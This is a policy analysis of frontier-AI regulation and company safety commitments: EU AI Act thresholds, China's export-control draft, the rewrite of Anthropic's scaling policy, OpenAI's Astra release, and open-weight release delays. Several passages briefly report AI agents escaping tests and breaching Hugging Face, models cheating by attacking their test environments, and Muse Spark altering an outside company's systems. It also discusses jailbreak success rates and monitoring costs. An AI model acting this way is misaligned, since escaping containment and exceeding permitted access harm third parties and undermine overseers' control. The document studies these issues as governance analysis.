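### What enforcement has produced

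The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. On 2 August 2026, it gained the power to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff at the time (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

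The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It asked more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia about safety, security and training methods (Borak 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

The Commission then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which AI agents had escaped from tests, including the Hugging Face breach. In October, Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* described these requests as an investigation, which was probably premature. On 9 November, ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported Commissioner Henna Virkkunen as saying that her staff had just sent the two companies more questions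 and that investigations might follow. She said the first three months of enforcement had consisted of questions and answers.

Virkkunen also said that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. The companies did not always know what their agents were doing. Close supervision of a few developers may therefore not prevent loss of control if the regulator depends on the developers' reports, which cannot include what the developers have missed.

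There is also a dispute about whether the Act covers these incidents. Some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market. Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. If the courts agree with the official, the Commission could act against a developer after an escape, but would have little power to supervise the tests beforehand.

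### Counting the operations

Compute makes a convenient trigger because developers can calculate it before they have anything to test. For language models, a common rule of thumb is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per active parameter to make a prediction and about four more to learn from the error. Active parameters are those the model uses for a given token, which in some models means all of them and in others only a small part of the network. The table applies this rule to two open-weight models, using their developers' published figures.

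| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 379% |

DeepSeek-V3 falls below the compute threshold and Llama 3.1 405B falls well above it. The Commission accepts compute estimates accurate to within 30%, and neither model's estimate is close enough to the threshold for that margin to matter. Both models came out before August 2025, so their developers have until August 2027 to comply.

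Choosing the right parameter count matters much more. The guidelines' formula uses total parameters, but it is only for models that use all their parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, which would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP and put it above the threshold. The Commission's general method counts the operations the computer actually performs, which gives the lower figure.

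A developer can instead estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed and the share of that speed in use. In one of its examples, the Commission assumes an Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and runs at half that on average. At this rate, 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in just over three weeks. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, the run would cost about $11 million, so a company does not have to be very large to reach the threshold.

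### Why compute drifts away from capability

Better algorithms and data let developers train more capable models with the same amount of compute. On DeepSeek's own tests, V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the training compute. DeepSeek later trained V3 further to produce R1, and a version of R1 came close to OpenAI's altered gpt-oss on SecureBio's tests. A model below the EU's compute threshold is therefore not necessarily far behind in biology.

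Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary, but it was still 10²⁵ FLOP in July 2026. It is not obvious whether the threshold should rise or fall. The Commission would have to raise it as the largest training runs grow if it is to keep singling out the most advanced models. But as dangerous abilities come to require less compute, the Commission would have to lower it to keep singling out dangerous models, which would bring more open developers under the stricter rules. The Act ties the adjustment to the state of the art, which suggests raising the threshold.

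Distillation widens the gap further, because the guidelines don't count the compute used to train the large model whose outputs the small one learns from. Suppose a company trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, one trillion of which it generated privately with a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Training takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and generating the private text, which the company must also count, takes about 0.8 × 10²⁴. The total is roughly a quarter of the threshold.

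Much of the recent progress has also come from computation after the main training run. Further training, such as on problems with checkable answers, counts towards the threshold, though a quick estimate based on the original training tokens will leave it out. Computation spent while people use the model does not count, so repeated attempts would raise gpt-oss's success rate at hacking without adding to its training compute.

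The Commission can respond to all of this by designating a model that falls below the compute threshold, but it has to notice the model first. For an open model, it would also have to act before release.

### Thresholds based on company size

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposed narrower criteria for American law. It would cover developers only if they trained models using more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test for catastrophic risks, publish the results and use an outside evaluator. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

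The financial condition protects newcomers, since a startup or university could spend $11 million on a training run without taking on a large company's compliance costs. This partly answers Howard's complaint that safety rules entrench the leading companies. The EU's fines protect small providers less. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so every provider with turnover below €500 million faces the same €15 million maximum.

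But revenue has little to do with danger. A small company that publishes a highly capable model can do as much harm as a large one, and someone who downloads the weights doesn't need the publisher's budget. The framework would exempt that small company, although a month later Dario Amodei asked for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models. Anthropic concedes part of the problem, saying that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. Such a threshold would bring back the tests that a compute threshold, at least as a first filter, was meant to avoid.

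### China's draft export controls

In October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed to use similar thresholds to control exports. Shivam, in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including core technologies of models trained on important Chinese data. It also covers models that meet technical thresholds:

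- training compute of 10²⁶ FLOP
- two trillion parameters or more
- a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards

Press accounts do not make clear whether a model must meet all of these criteria or only one. The difference matters for models such as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules*. It therefore exceeds the second threshold, but it may not reach the first. If it used the same share of its parameters for each token as DeepSeek-V3 and trained on 30 trillion tokens, both of which are assumptions, its training would have taken about 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the European threshold but well below the Chinese one. Ten models will always meet the ranking criterion, however capable or harmless they are.

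Shivam also cites a report that the draft exempts weights that are already public, which would include Kimi K3's. Sending a future model's weights abroad might require a licence if the model exceeds the thresholds. Foreign customers could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and paid connections to the developers' servers. The consultation closed on 15 November 2026, and it is unclear what the ministries will keep.

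China's motives are probably mixed. In July its commerce ministry discussed licensing for both open and closed models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. A policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2026) links these talks to Beijing's growing concern about Chinese companies' hacking-capable models, which favors centralization. But China also has reasons to keep publishing open models. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes China's support for open weights as a hedge against American restrictions on computing exports. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), describes the draft as a possible shift away from that support.

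The EU and China would both set special rules for the most advanced models, but for different purposes. A provider that crosses the EU's threshold has to test its model and manage the risks, and may then publish it. A Chinese developer might need the state's permission to give foreigners the weights, regardless of how the model did on safety tests. Foreigners without the weights could still use the model on Chinese servers, but this would make them more dependent on companies that Beijing can direct, which is the kind of domination the decentralizing camp fears. Beijing could also end up cutting off the American startups that asked Washington in July to preserve their access to Chinese models.

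The commerce ministry promises to clear open-source technologies as soon as developers file the paperwork. If it keeps that promise, the licence may amount to a register of exports, and most of the flow of open models would continue. But even if the ministry clears every filing now, it could start refusing them later. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft as Beijing making clear that it can stop the outflow, although it is not doing so.

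## Anthropic's scaling policy: an if-then commitment that was rewritten

The EU and China impose thresholds on developers. In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, imposed some on itself. It promised to stop training more capable models whenever its protections fell behind their abilities. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a narrower one that depends on what its rivals do, though it kept the protections it had already built.

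### How an if-then commitment works

Anthropic had made an if-then commitment, in which a developer promises to have specified protections in place if a model shows a specified dangerous ability, and to wait if they are not ready. Holden Karnofsky explained the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment. He discloses that he helped the evaluation group METR develop the idea in 2023, that he is married to Anthropic's president, and that through her he has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

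His main example is a model that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The commitment has four parts:

1. The tripwire is the ability that changes the rules. Karnofsky imagines an attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, such as more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon.
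2. The test shows how close a model is to the tripwire. Ideally, researchers would give the model to one group of novices, give another group only textbooks and a search engine, and see who could build the weapon. Since nobody can run that experiment, developers use harmless laboratory tasks or, more often, written questions.
3. The required protection has two halves. The developer may offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them.
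4. The consequence applies when the developer cannot provide that protection. It must not release the model or even keep it, which probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

People who disagree about the risk can sign the same if-then commitment, because they only have to agree on what to do if the dangerous ability appears. Someone who expects dangerous models soon will expect the protections to be needed soon, while a sceptic will expect to do little more than some testing.

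This settles a disagreement about timing, but the two camps also disagree about who should hold the most capable models. Karnofsky sees a case for a rule that nobody may publish the weights of a model past the tripwire, because anyone could remove the protections from a published model. He doesn't apply that rule to every danger, since some risks might justify guarding a closed model more carefully but not giving up the benefits of an open one.

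In May 2024 sixteen companies made similar promises, known as the Seoul commitments. They agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and to explain how they would stay below those thresholds. They would set them with advice from trusted parties, including their home governments. In the extreme case, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all." But the companies set their own thresholds, so the strength of this promise depends on what each defines as intolerable.

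Karnofsky saw voluntary promises as prototypes for regulation and thought they were unlikely to keep risks low on their own. He hoped that formal standards and outside audits would begin to matter within one to two years, and that lawmakers could then pass laws requiring the practices that had worked.

### The promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) based its first Responsible Scaling Policy on the safety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous microbes. It placed its models of the time at AI Safety Level 2, or ASL-2. ASL-3 would apply to a model that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would set up security to protect the model's weights from criminals and make theft expensive even for states. It would release the model only if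 experts had tried and failed to get the model to help them cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic wanted to detect when a model was nearing a dangerous level of capability, before it got there. It measured progress in effective compute, roughly the computation a model would have needed without later improvements in training methods. It aimed to design tests that would trigger a warning while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level, and to repeat them after every fourfold increase. A model that fell just short of triggering a warning could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still be below the dangerous level by a factor of 1.5.

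If the test gave a warning and the protections were not ready, Anthropic would pause training. It might then conclude that the test had been too cautious, write a new one and continue. Otherwise it would wait. If the model had already passed the next level, the company would also lock down the weights and consider deleting them. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the pause as perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

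Under the policy, Anthropic also measured risk against a world without other advanced AI systems, so another company's dangerous model would not make one from Anthropic acceptable. This is the absolute rule discussed in the gpt-oss case. Anthropic could lower a model's safety level if society's defences against biological or cyber attack improved, which offered the decentralizing camp a possible route to wider access. It could also loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing toward imminent global catastrophe, but only in consultation with governments.

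### Amendments before ASL-3

Anthropic changed several of these terms before it had to apply them. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records the following:

- In October 2024 the company dropped the sixfold buffer and extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six. It also stopped treating early signs of self-replication as an automatic trigger for ASL-3. They would now lead to more testing.
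- In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.
- On 14 May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with real access to the weights, from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections later that month. It justified the insider exemption by saying that it feared misuse by large numbers of people, which a widely shared way around the safeguards would enable more easily than theft would. The argument is reasonable, but the timing shows a weakness of promises that a company can amend. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic had learned something about the threat or had found the original standard too hard to meet.

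Anthropic had also allowed for the marginal rule in a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). If a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, and this created a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements because its own contribution to the risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Karnofsky had recommended escape clauses of this kind in 2024, so that careful companies would not be left behind by careless ones.

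### The rewrite of February 2026

The pause commitment itself stayed in the policy until 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Version 3.0 then separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
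|---|---|---|---|
| Protections are not ready | Pause training or delay release | Use temporary measures of equal strength, or else withdraw the model or delete its weights; pause training of equally capable models until security is ready | Promise a delay only in two situations, both defined by rivals' progress or conduct |
| A rival goes ahead without protections | No excuse, outside an extreme emergency | Anthropic may lower its requirements | Anthropic may proceed, with the approval of its board and trust if the comparison with rivals is a major reason |
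| Protections for the most dangerous models | Define ASL-4 before training ASL-3 models | Expect to require ASL-4, with details to follow | Recommend strong protections to the industry; set more modest plans for the company |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. For now, this means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. First, if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is well protected, it will delay until its own protections match theirs.

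The most likely case seems to lie between these, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, and Anthropic makes no promise to delay in that case. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. If it cannot establish the facts about its rivals, the 2026 promise to delay does not apply, whereas the 2025 policy required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it.

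Version 3.0 also weakened the protections planned for higher levels. In 2025 Anthropic expected to require ASL-4 protections for a model that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction. Version 3.0 has a similar threshold, for models that help expert teams make weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. But the company now plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. It only recommends the higher standard, which would probably include security against capable state attackers, to the industry.

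### Anthropic's reasons, and some replies

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said that it had met ASL-3 at "reasonable costs" and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's first. It then gave three reasons for changing the policy.

One problem was that the thresholds turned out to be much more ambiguous than Anthropic had expected. According to Karnofsky, the quick tests are easier than making a weapon, so a model that fails them is probably safe, but a model that passes them may or may not be dangerous. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick biology tests. The company supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared by the time it ended. Anthropic applied the protections as a precaution but could not use such uncertain evidence to persuade anyone else to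 act.

Anthropic had also hoped that governments would step in as models crossed thresholds, but found that politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth. It believed, too, that one company might be unable to achieve the highest protections. As an example, it cited a report by RAND, a research organization, that calls its top security standard, SL5, "currently not possible." But version 3.0 mostly recommends security close to SL4, the next standard down. One company may be unable to reach that level either, but the quotation doesn't show this because it is about SL5.

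The company's main argument for dropping the unconditional halt is that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. This could well be true, but any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and if they all do, nobody stops. In 2023, Anthropic had also considered its rivals and decided that their risks did not justify its own. It says the situation it fears has not yet arisen, so it changed the promise in anticipation.

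*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a broader criticism. It suggests that people in 2020 would have chosen deceptive behaviour, or a model that pretends to share its developers' aims, as tripwires. Models have now done these things or come close, and the post argues that companies should therefore pause until they know what protections would be adequate. Nobody made those commitments, and people in 2020 might have chosen badly. Still, Anthropic did something similar with self-replication, which it chose as a trigger in 2023. A year later, it decided that the ability, at the level it had specified, did not require ASL-3 protections.

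The rewrite is also in tension with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic's 2025 policy was partly meant to satisfy. The companies that signed them promised not to develop a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. A company can reconcile developing such a model with this promise by counting only the risk it adds to what rivals have already created, but the promise then restrains the company less as the overall danger grows.

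### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

OpenAI had also moved away from a fixed stopping point. Karnofsky writes that under its original framework, from December 2023, the company could deploy a model only if its risk after protections was "medium" or lower, and could continue developing it only if that risk was "high" or lower. The 2025 framework specifies the safeguards that a High or Critical model needs. It also contains the clause, discussed in the gpt-oss case, that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards in response to a rival. Fortune reported that critics singled out this clause.

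As written, OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's footnote from the same spring. OpenAI can use its clause only after a rival has released a system, while Anthropic could use its footnote when a rival was about to cross a threshold. OpenAI must also remain more protective than the rival, which Anthropic's footnote did not require. But each company would judge for itself whether it had met its own conditions.

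The model that became GPT-6 Astra tested the framework in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

OpenAI halted work more broadly because its agents had breached Hugging Face in July. It suspended some uses of its models in its research clusters and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research." The new monitoring alone used computing power equal to about 20%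 of what the monitored models needed to run. At publication, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning.

OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical. The model had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and built working attacks from them. OpenAI nevertheless judged its safeguards sufficient for release. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI released Astra on 3 September as the most capable model it had broadly deployed, 27 days after first announcing that Astra might be Critical.

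OpenAI did have evidence that Astra was better protected than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5% of the prohibited requests in tests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol. In other tests, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI also added more layers of monitoring and limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

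But it is hard to say whether Astra passed, because OpenAI had not clearly defined what counted as passing. Its framework calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI used the same words when it approved the release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 framework, had already called the standard for High models very vague, since nobody could tell how much assurance would be enough. OpenAI set no number in advance, so a refusal rate of 91.5% could be read as a success or, given the other 8.5%, as a warning.

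### Did cost decide which promises survived?

This history suggests the hypothesis that companies carry out the protections they can afford, but drop expensive commitments to halt or make them depend on what rivals do. Anthropic's record fits fairly well. It built the ASL-3 protections and promised to keep protections at least as strong, whatever its competitors do. But it made its unconditional pause conditional and moved the most demanding protections into a list of recommendations. OpenAI's change between 2023 and 2025, from limits on how dangerous a model could be to a list of safeguards, also fits the hypothesis.

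Some of the evidence counts against it. Anthropic expected the ASL-3 security standard to require roughly 5 to 10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks, and it applied the ASL-3 protections before it was sure that any model needed them. A company looking only for savings could have used the ambiguous test results as a reason to wait.

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are stronger evidence against the simple version. The company stopped valuable training while competitors could continue, and it reported large costs. In *Path to Astra*, it based the case for release on Astra's own safeguards and did not invoke its clause about rivals.

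These pauses, however, differed from the one Anthropic had promised in 2023. The two-week pause followed a breach, so it was more a response to an accident than a commitment triggered by a test. The August restrictions on Astra did follow from test results, but they covered only work that did not meet the new controls. OpenAI chose the conditions for resuming and decided when it had met them. Anthropic's original pause could have lasted indefinitely, because ending it might have required solving a problem with no known solution. The evidence therefore better fits a modified hypothesis that a company will accept the losses from a halt when it can see how to end it, but is reluctant to bind itself to one with no foreseeable end.

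Cost may still not explain why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause alone. Anthropic says that stopping alone would achieve little and might make the world less safe. A company that believed this would have dropped the commitment even if pausing cost it little, so the February rewrite cannot show which motive mattered more. Anthropic has promised to delay if it has a clear lead, or if all its closest rivals are well protected. In either case it could no longer call a delay futile, so refusing to delay would suggest that cost was the real obstacle.

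### What the decentralizing camp gets

For people who fear domination by a few companies, the main difficulty is that Anthropic chooses the tripwire, runs most of the tests and can rewrite the promise. Under version 3.0, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, decide whether the company has assessed the risk adequately. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company. Outsiders have no vote on the changes, and Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four revisions between 2 April and 8 July.

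Outsiders now get more information. Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with some parts removed. It must commission an outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. The reviewers see nearly everything and can publish their disagreements. But Anthropic selects them, its own officers and governing bodies decide whether the omissions are large enough to require a review, and the reviewers cannot stop a release. Employees can report violations anonymously, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep them quiet about safety.

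One of Anthropic's recommendations addresses domination directly. Once AI can dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, developers should show that even malicious insiders could not use it to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require controls on everyone, including the chief executive. Unlike most safeguards against misuse by customers, such controls would give outsiders some protection against the people who hold the most powerful systems. But they are among the measures that Anthropic will not promise to adopt alone. On its own, it plans to keep comprehensive records of AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour, including by employees.

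Legislation could stop companies from amending their promises at will. Laws in California and New York and the EU's codes of practice have begun to require developers to create and publish safety frameworks, and Anthropic says policies like its own informed them. But requiring a developer to publish a framework is weaker than requiring it to stop at a particular tripwire, and a law that required stopping would give a regulator the power that Howard and the Cato commentary fear.

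Another limitation is that the policy obliges Anthropic to restrict a model if tests find it dangerous, but lets the company keep the weights to itself if they find it harmless. To serve both camps, the policy would also have to commit Anthropic to making models that stay below the tripwire more widely available by a stated date.

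## Antitrust relief in exchange for delayed open releases

In *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026), Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed giving competing developers antitrust protection to cooperate on security. Any developer that claimed this protection would have to commit to publishing capable open-weight versions of its models, which Anthropic's policy does not do. The developer would release them on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

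The authors' main concern is China's lead in open models. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, and American models 36.5%. They blame this partly on irregular American releases, since businesses can't plan around models that may never come. They also worry about the Chinese models themselves. In a 2025 government test, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American models.

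They admit that the trade would be hard to design, because the published models would have to be strong enough to beat the Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the developers' intellectual property. They think some models could meet all three conditions, but only a narrow range.

### Why developers want a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a legal provision that protects companies from liability if they meet stated conditions. AI developers want one because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. According to Just Security, the law is too unclear for a company's lawyers to let its researchers contact rivals directly about security problems. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models already on the market. Lawfare suggests they may have feared more scrutiny if they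 had worked on unreleased ones.

Companies already have some protection, because the two federal antitrust agencies said in 2014 that sharing technical information about cyberattacks is unlikely to cause antitrust problems. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that this doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation.

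Developers want that wider permission too. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down until safety research could catch up, and said that coordinating the pace would require an antitrust waiver. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would not wait for a waiver. Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI development. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint quotes both men. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

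Current and former antitrust officials doubt that AI companies need this relief. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the combination would protect the leading companies from competition. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said the law already permits legitimate cooperation on safety. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet with any developer that has a concern.

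These offers weaken the Manhattan Institute's bargain. If developers can get reassurance about security work from the Justice Department without giving anything in return, they have little reason to release open models in exchange for it. They might give up a good deal for permission to slow down together, but that is also the kind of cooperation most likely to turn into a cartel.

### What each camp would trade

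The centralizing camp would get faster warnings between companies about break-ins and theft, an outside test before each open release, and a period during which the newest models stay closed. In return, it would have to accept that developers will regularly publish weights they can never recall.

The decentralizing camp would get a dependable supply of American models that people can run and modify. Because any company with servers could offer these models, competition should push their price towards the cost of running them. In return, this camp would give up immediate access to the best models and let the companies it most distrusts cooperate under legal protection. Whether the trade is worthwhile for this camp depends largely on how old the models are when they are released.

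### The adaptation buffer

The case for releasing models late comes from Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) responds to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from malicious users by tracking chips, guarding weights and adding safeguards. She agrees that such users could cause a catastrophe, but thinks trying to deny them access indefinitely would fail and threaten freedom.

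Her argument depends on the difference between the cost of staying at the frontier and the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability. Training the best model gets more expensive every year, so governments can watch the few companies that can afford it. But once a model can, say, help a novice attack a power grid, the cost of matching that ability falls quickly. Within a couple of years, a task that needed a world-class computing cluster may run on a gaming computer. A government trying to suppress the ability would have to watch more and more people and would become less effective at it.

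Toner suggests using the time before an AI ability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare for its misuse. For example, software companies could build the newest models into their defensive tools, and health authorities could improve disease monitoring. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already urged governments to reduce the harm from AI that does spread, as well as trying to limit the spread.

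Toner would lengthen the buffer by having developers keep new abilities private for a while and having researchers forecast dangerous abilities earlier, so that defenders could start preparing before a model has them. She warns that even this may fail if AI advances very fast, and that it does not address the danger of AI escaping human control. The Manhattan Institute's trade would therefore do little for members of the centralizing camp who mainly fear loss of control.

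### How long should the delay be?

Suppose that the best rival open models trail the frontier by *L* months, and that an American developer publishes the weights of its best model *D* months after the model first appears. Then:

- time for defenders = the smaller of *D* and *L*
- lead over rival open models at release = *L* − *D*

A negative lead means that rivals have already published something better. With the UK AI Security Institute's estimate that open models trail by four to seven months, the results are:

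| Delay | Lead at release | Time for defenders |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 to 5 months | 2 months |
| 4 months | 0 to 3 months | 4 months |
| 7 months | −3 to 0 months | 4 to 7 months |
| 12 months | −8 to −5 months | 4 to 7 months |

After a twelve-month delay, the American model would be five to eight months behind the best open alternative, so it would add little competition in capability. The last five to eight months of the delay would not help defenders either, because a rival would already have published a similar model. A four-month delay might give the American model a small lead but would leave defenders only four months to prepare.

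For any delay shorter than *L*, the lead for American open models and the defenders' preparation time add up to *L*. Changing the delay therefore only changes how the two camps split that time, and each extra month of lead leaves defenders one month less to prepare.

If defenders need *P* months and rivals trail by *L* months, a useful delay has to be at least *P* but shorter than *L*. Suppose defenders need five months and rivals trail by seven. A delay of five or six months would then narrowly satisfy both camps. If rivals trail by four, no delay would work, and defenders would run out of time even if American developers published nothing. Early warning gives defenders a head start. A month's notice, roughly what OpenAI gave with Astra, would reduce the shortest acceptable delay in this example from five months to four.

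A fixed schedule narrows the window further. If a developer published a four-month-old model every six months, its newest open model would be ten months old just before the next release. If rivals trailed the developer by seven months, the open model would be ahead of theirs for the first three months of each cycle and behind for the last three.

Users care about more than a model's ability, however. A hospital or government agency that won't run a Chinese model might gladly use a year-old American one. A release delayed by twelve months could still be worthwhile for such users, although it would not meet the institute's own aim of beating the Chinese alternatives.

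### What closes the window

The parties to the trade do not control *L*, because Chinese developers could publish sooner and American tests would not slow them down. In August 2026 the White House told leading American developers that its voluntary testing programme would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

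The gap may be wider for the most dangerous abilities. In April 2026, Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was good at finding software vulnerabilities, and strictly limited access to it. About seven months later, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* still expected China to need some months to match Mythos. An average gap across many tests could therefore understate the buffer for a particular ability.

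Distillation can also close the window long before anyone publishes a model's weights. If the safe harbour helped developers stop distillation, the two halves of the trade would support each other, because rivals would fall further behind and both camps would gain from the extra time. Developers have made some progress separately. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that attempts to extract a model's private reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra's original safeguards, but 0.2% of the time against those of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and rivals can still learn from the answers that every customer sees.

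Defenders also need different amounts of time in different fields. Amodei has said that defending against engineered pandemic viruses would take several years at best, and a release delay shorter than the rivals' lag can't provide that much time. A delay might work for hacking, where some repairs take only weeks, but developers would have to remove a model's dangerous biological capabilities before releasing it or keep the model closed.

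### Earlier releases and the bill in Congress

Musk's company, then called xAI, has tried both delays in this example. It published the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024, about four months after announcing the model, and those of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, about a year after Grok 2 came out. By the second release, stronger open models such as DeepSeek's R1 were already available. These releases show that a company can give away an old model and keep selling newer ones. They provide little evidence about the risk, because neither model was comparable in ability to today's frontier models.

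Meta's plans are closer to the Manhattan Institute's proposal, but they are still voluntary. The company launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026 and promised in August to publish its weights. According to Tech Policy Press, Meta kept version 1.1 closed and plans to release the weights of version 1.2. Version 1.1 had reached an outside company's systems during a security test and altered them, so Meta's schedule does not ensure safety unless someone checks version 1.2 before its release.

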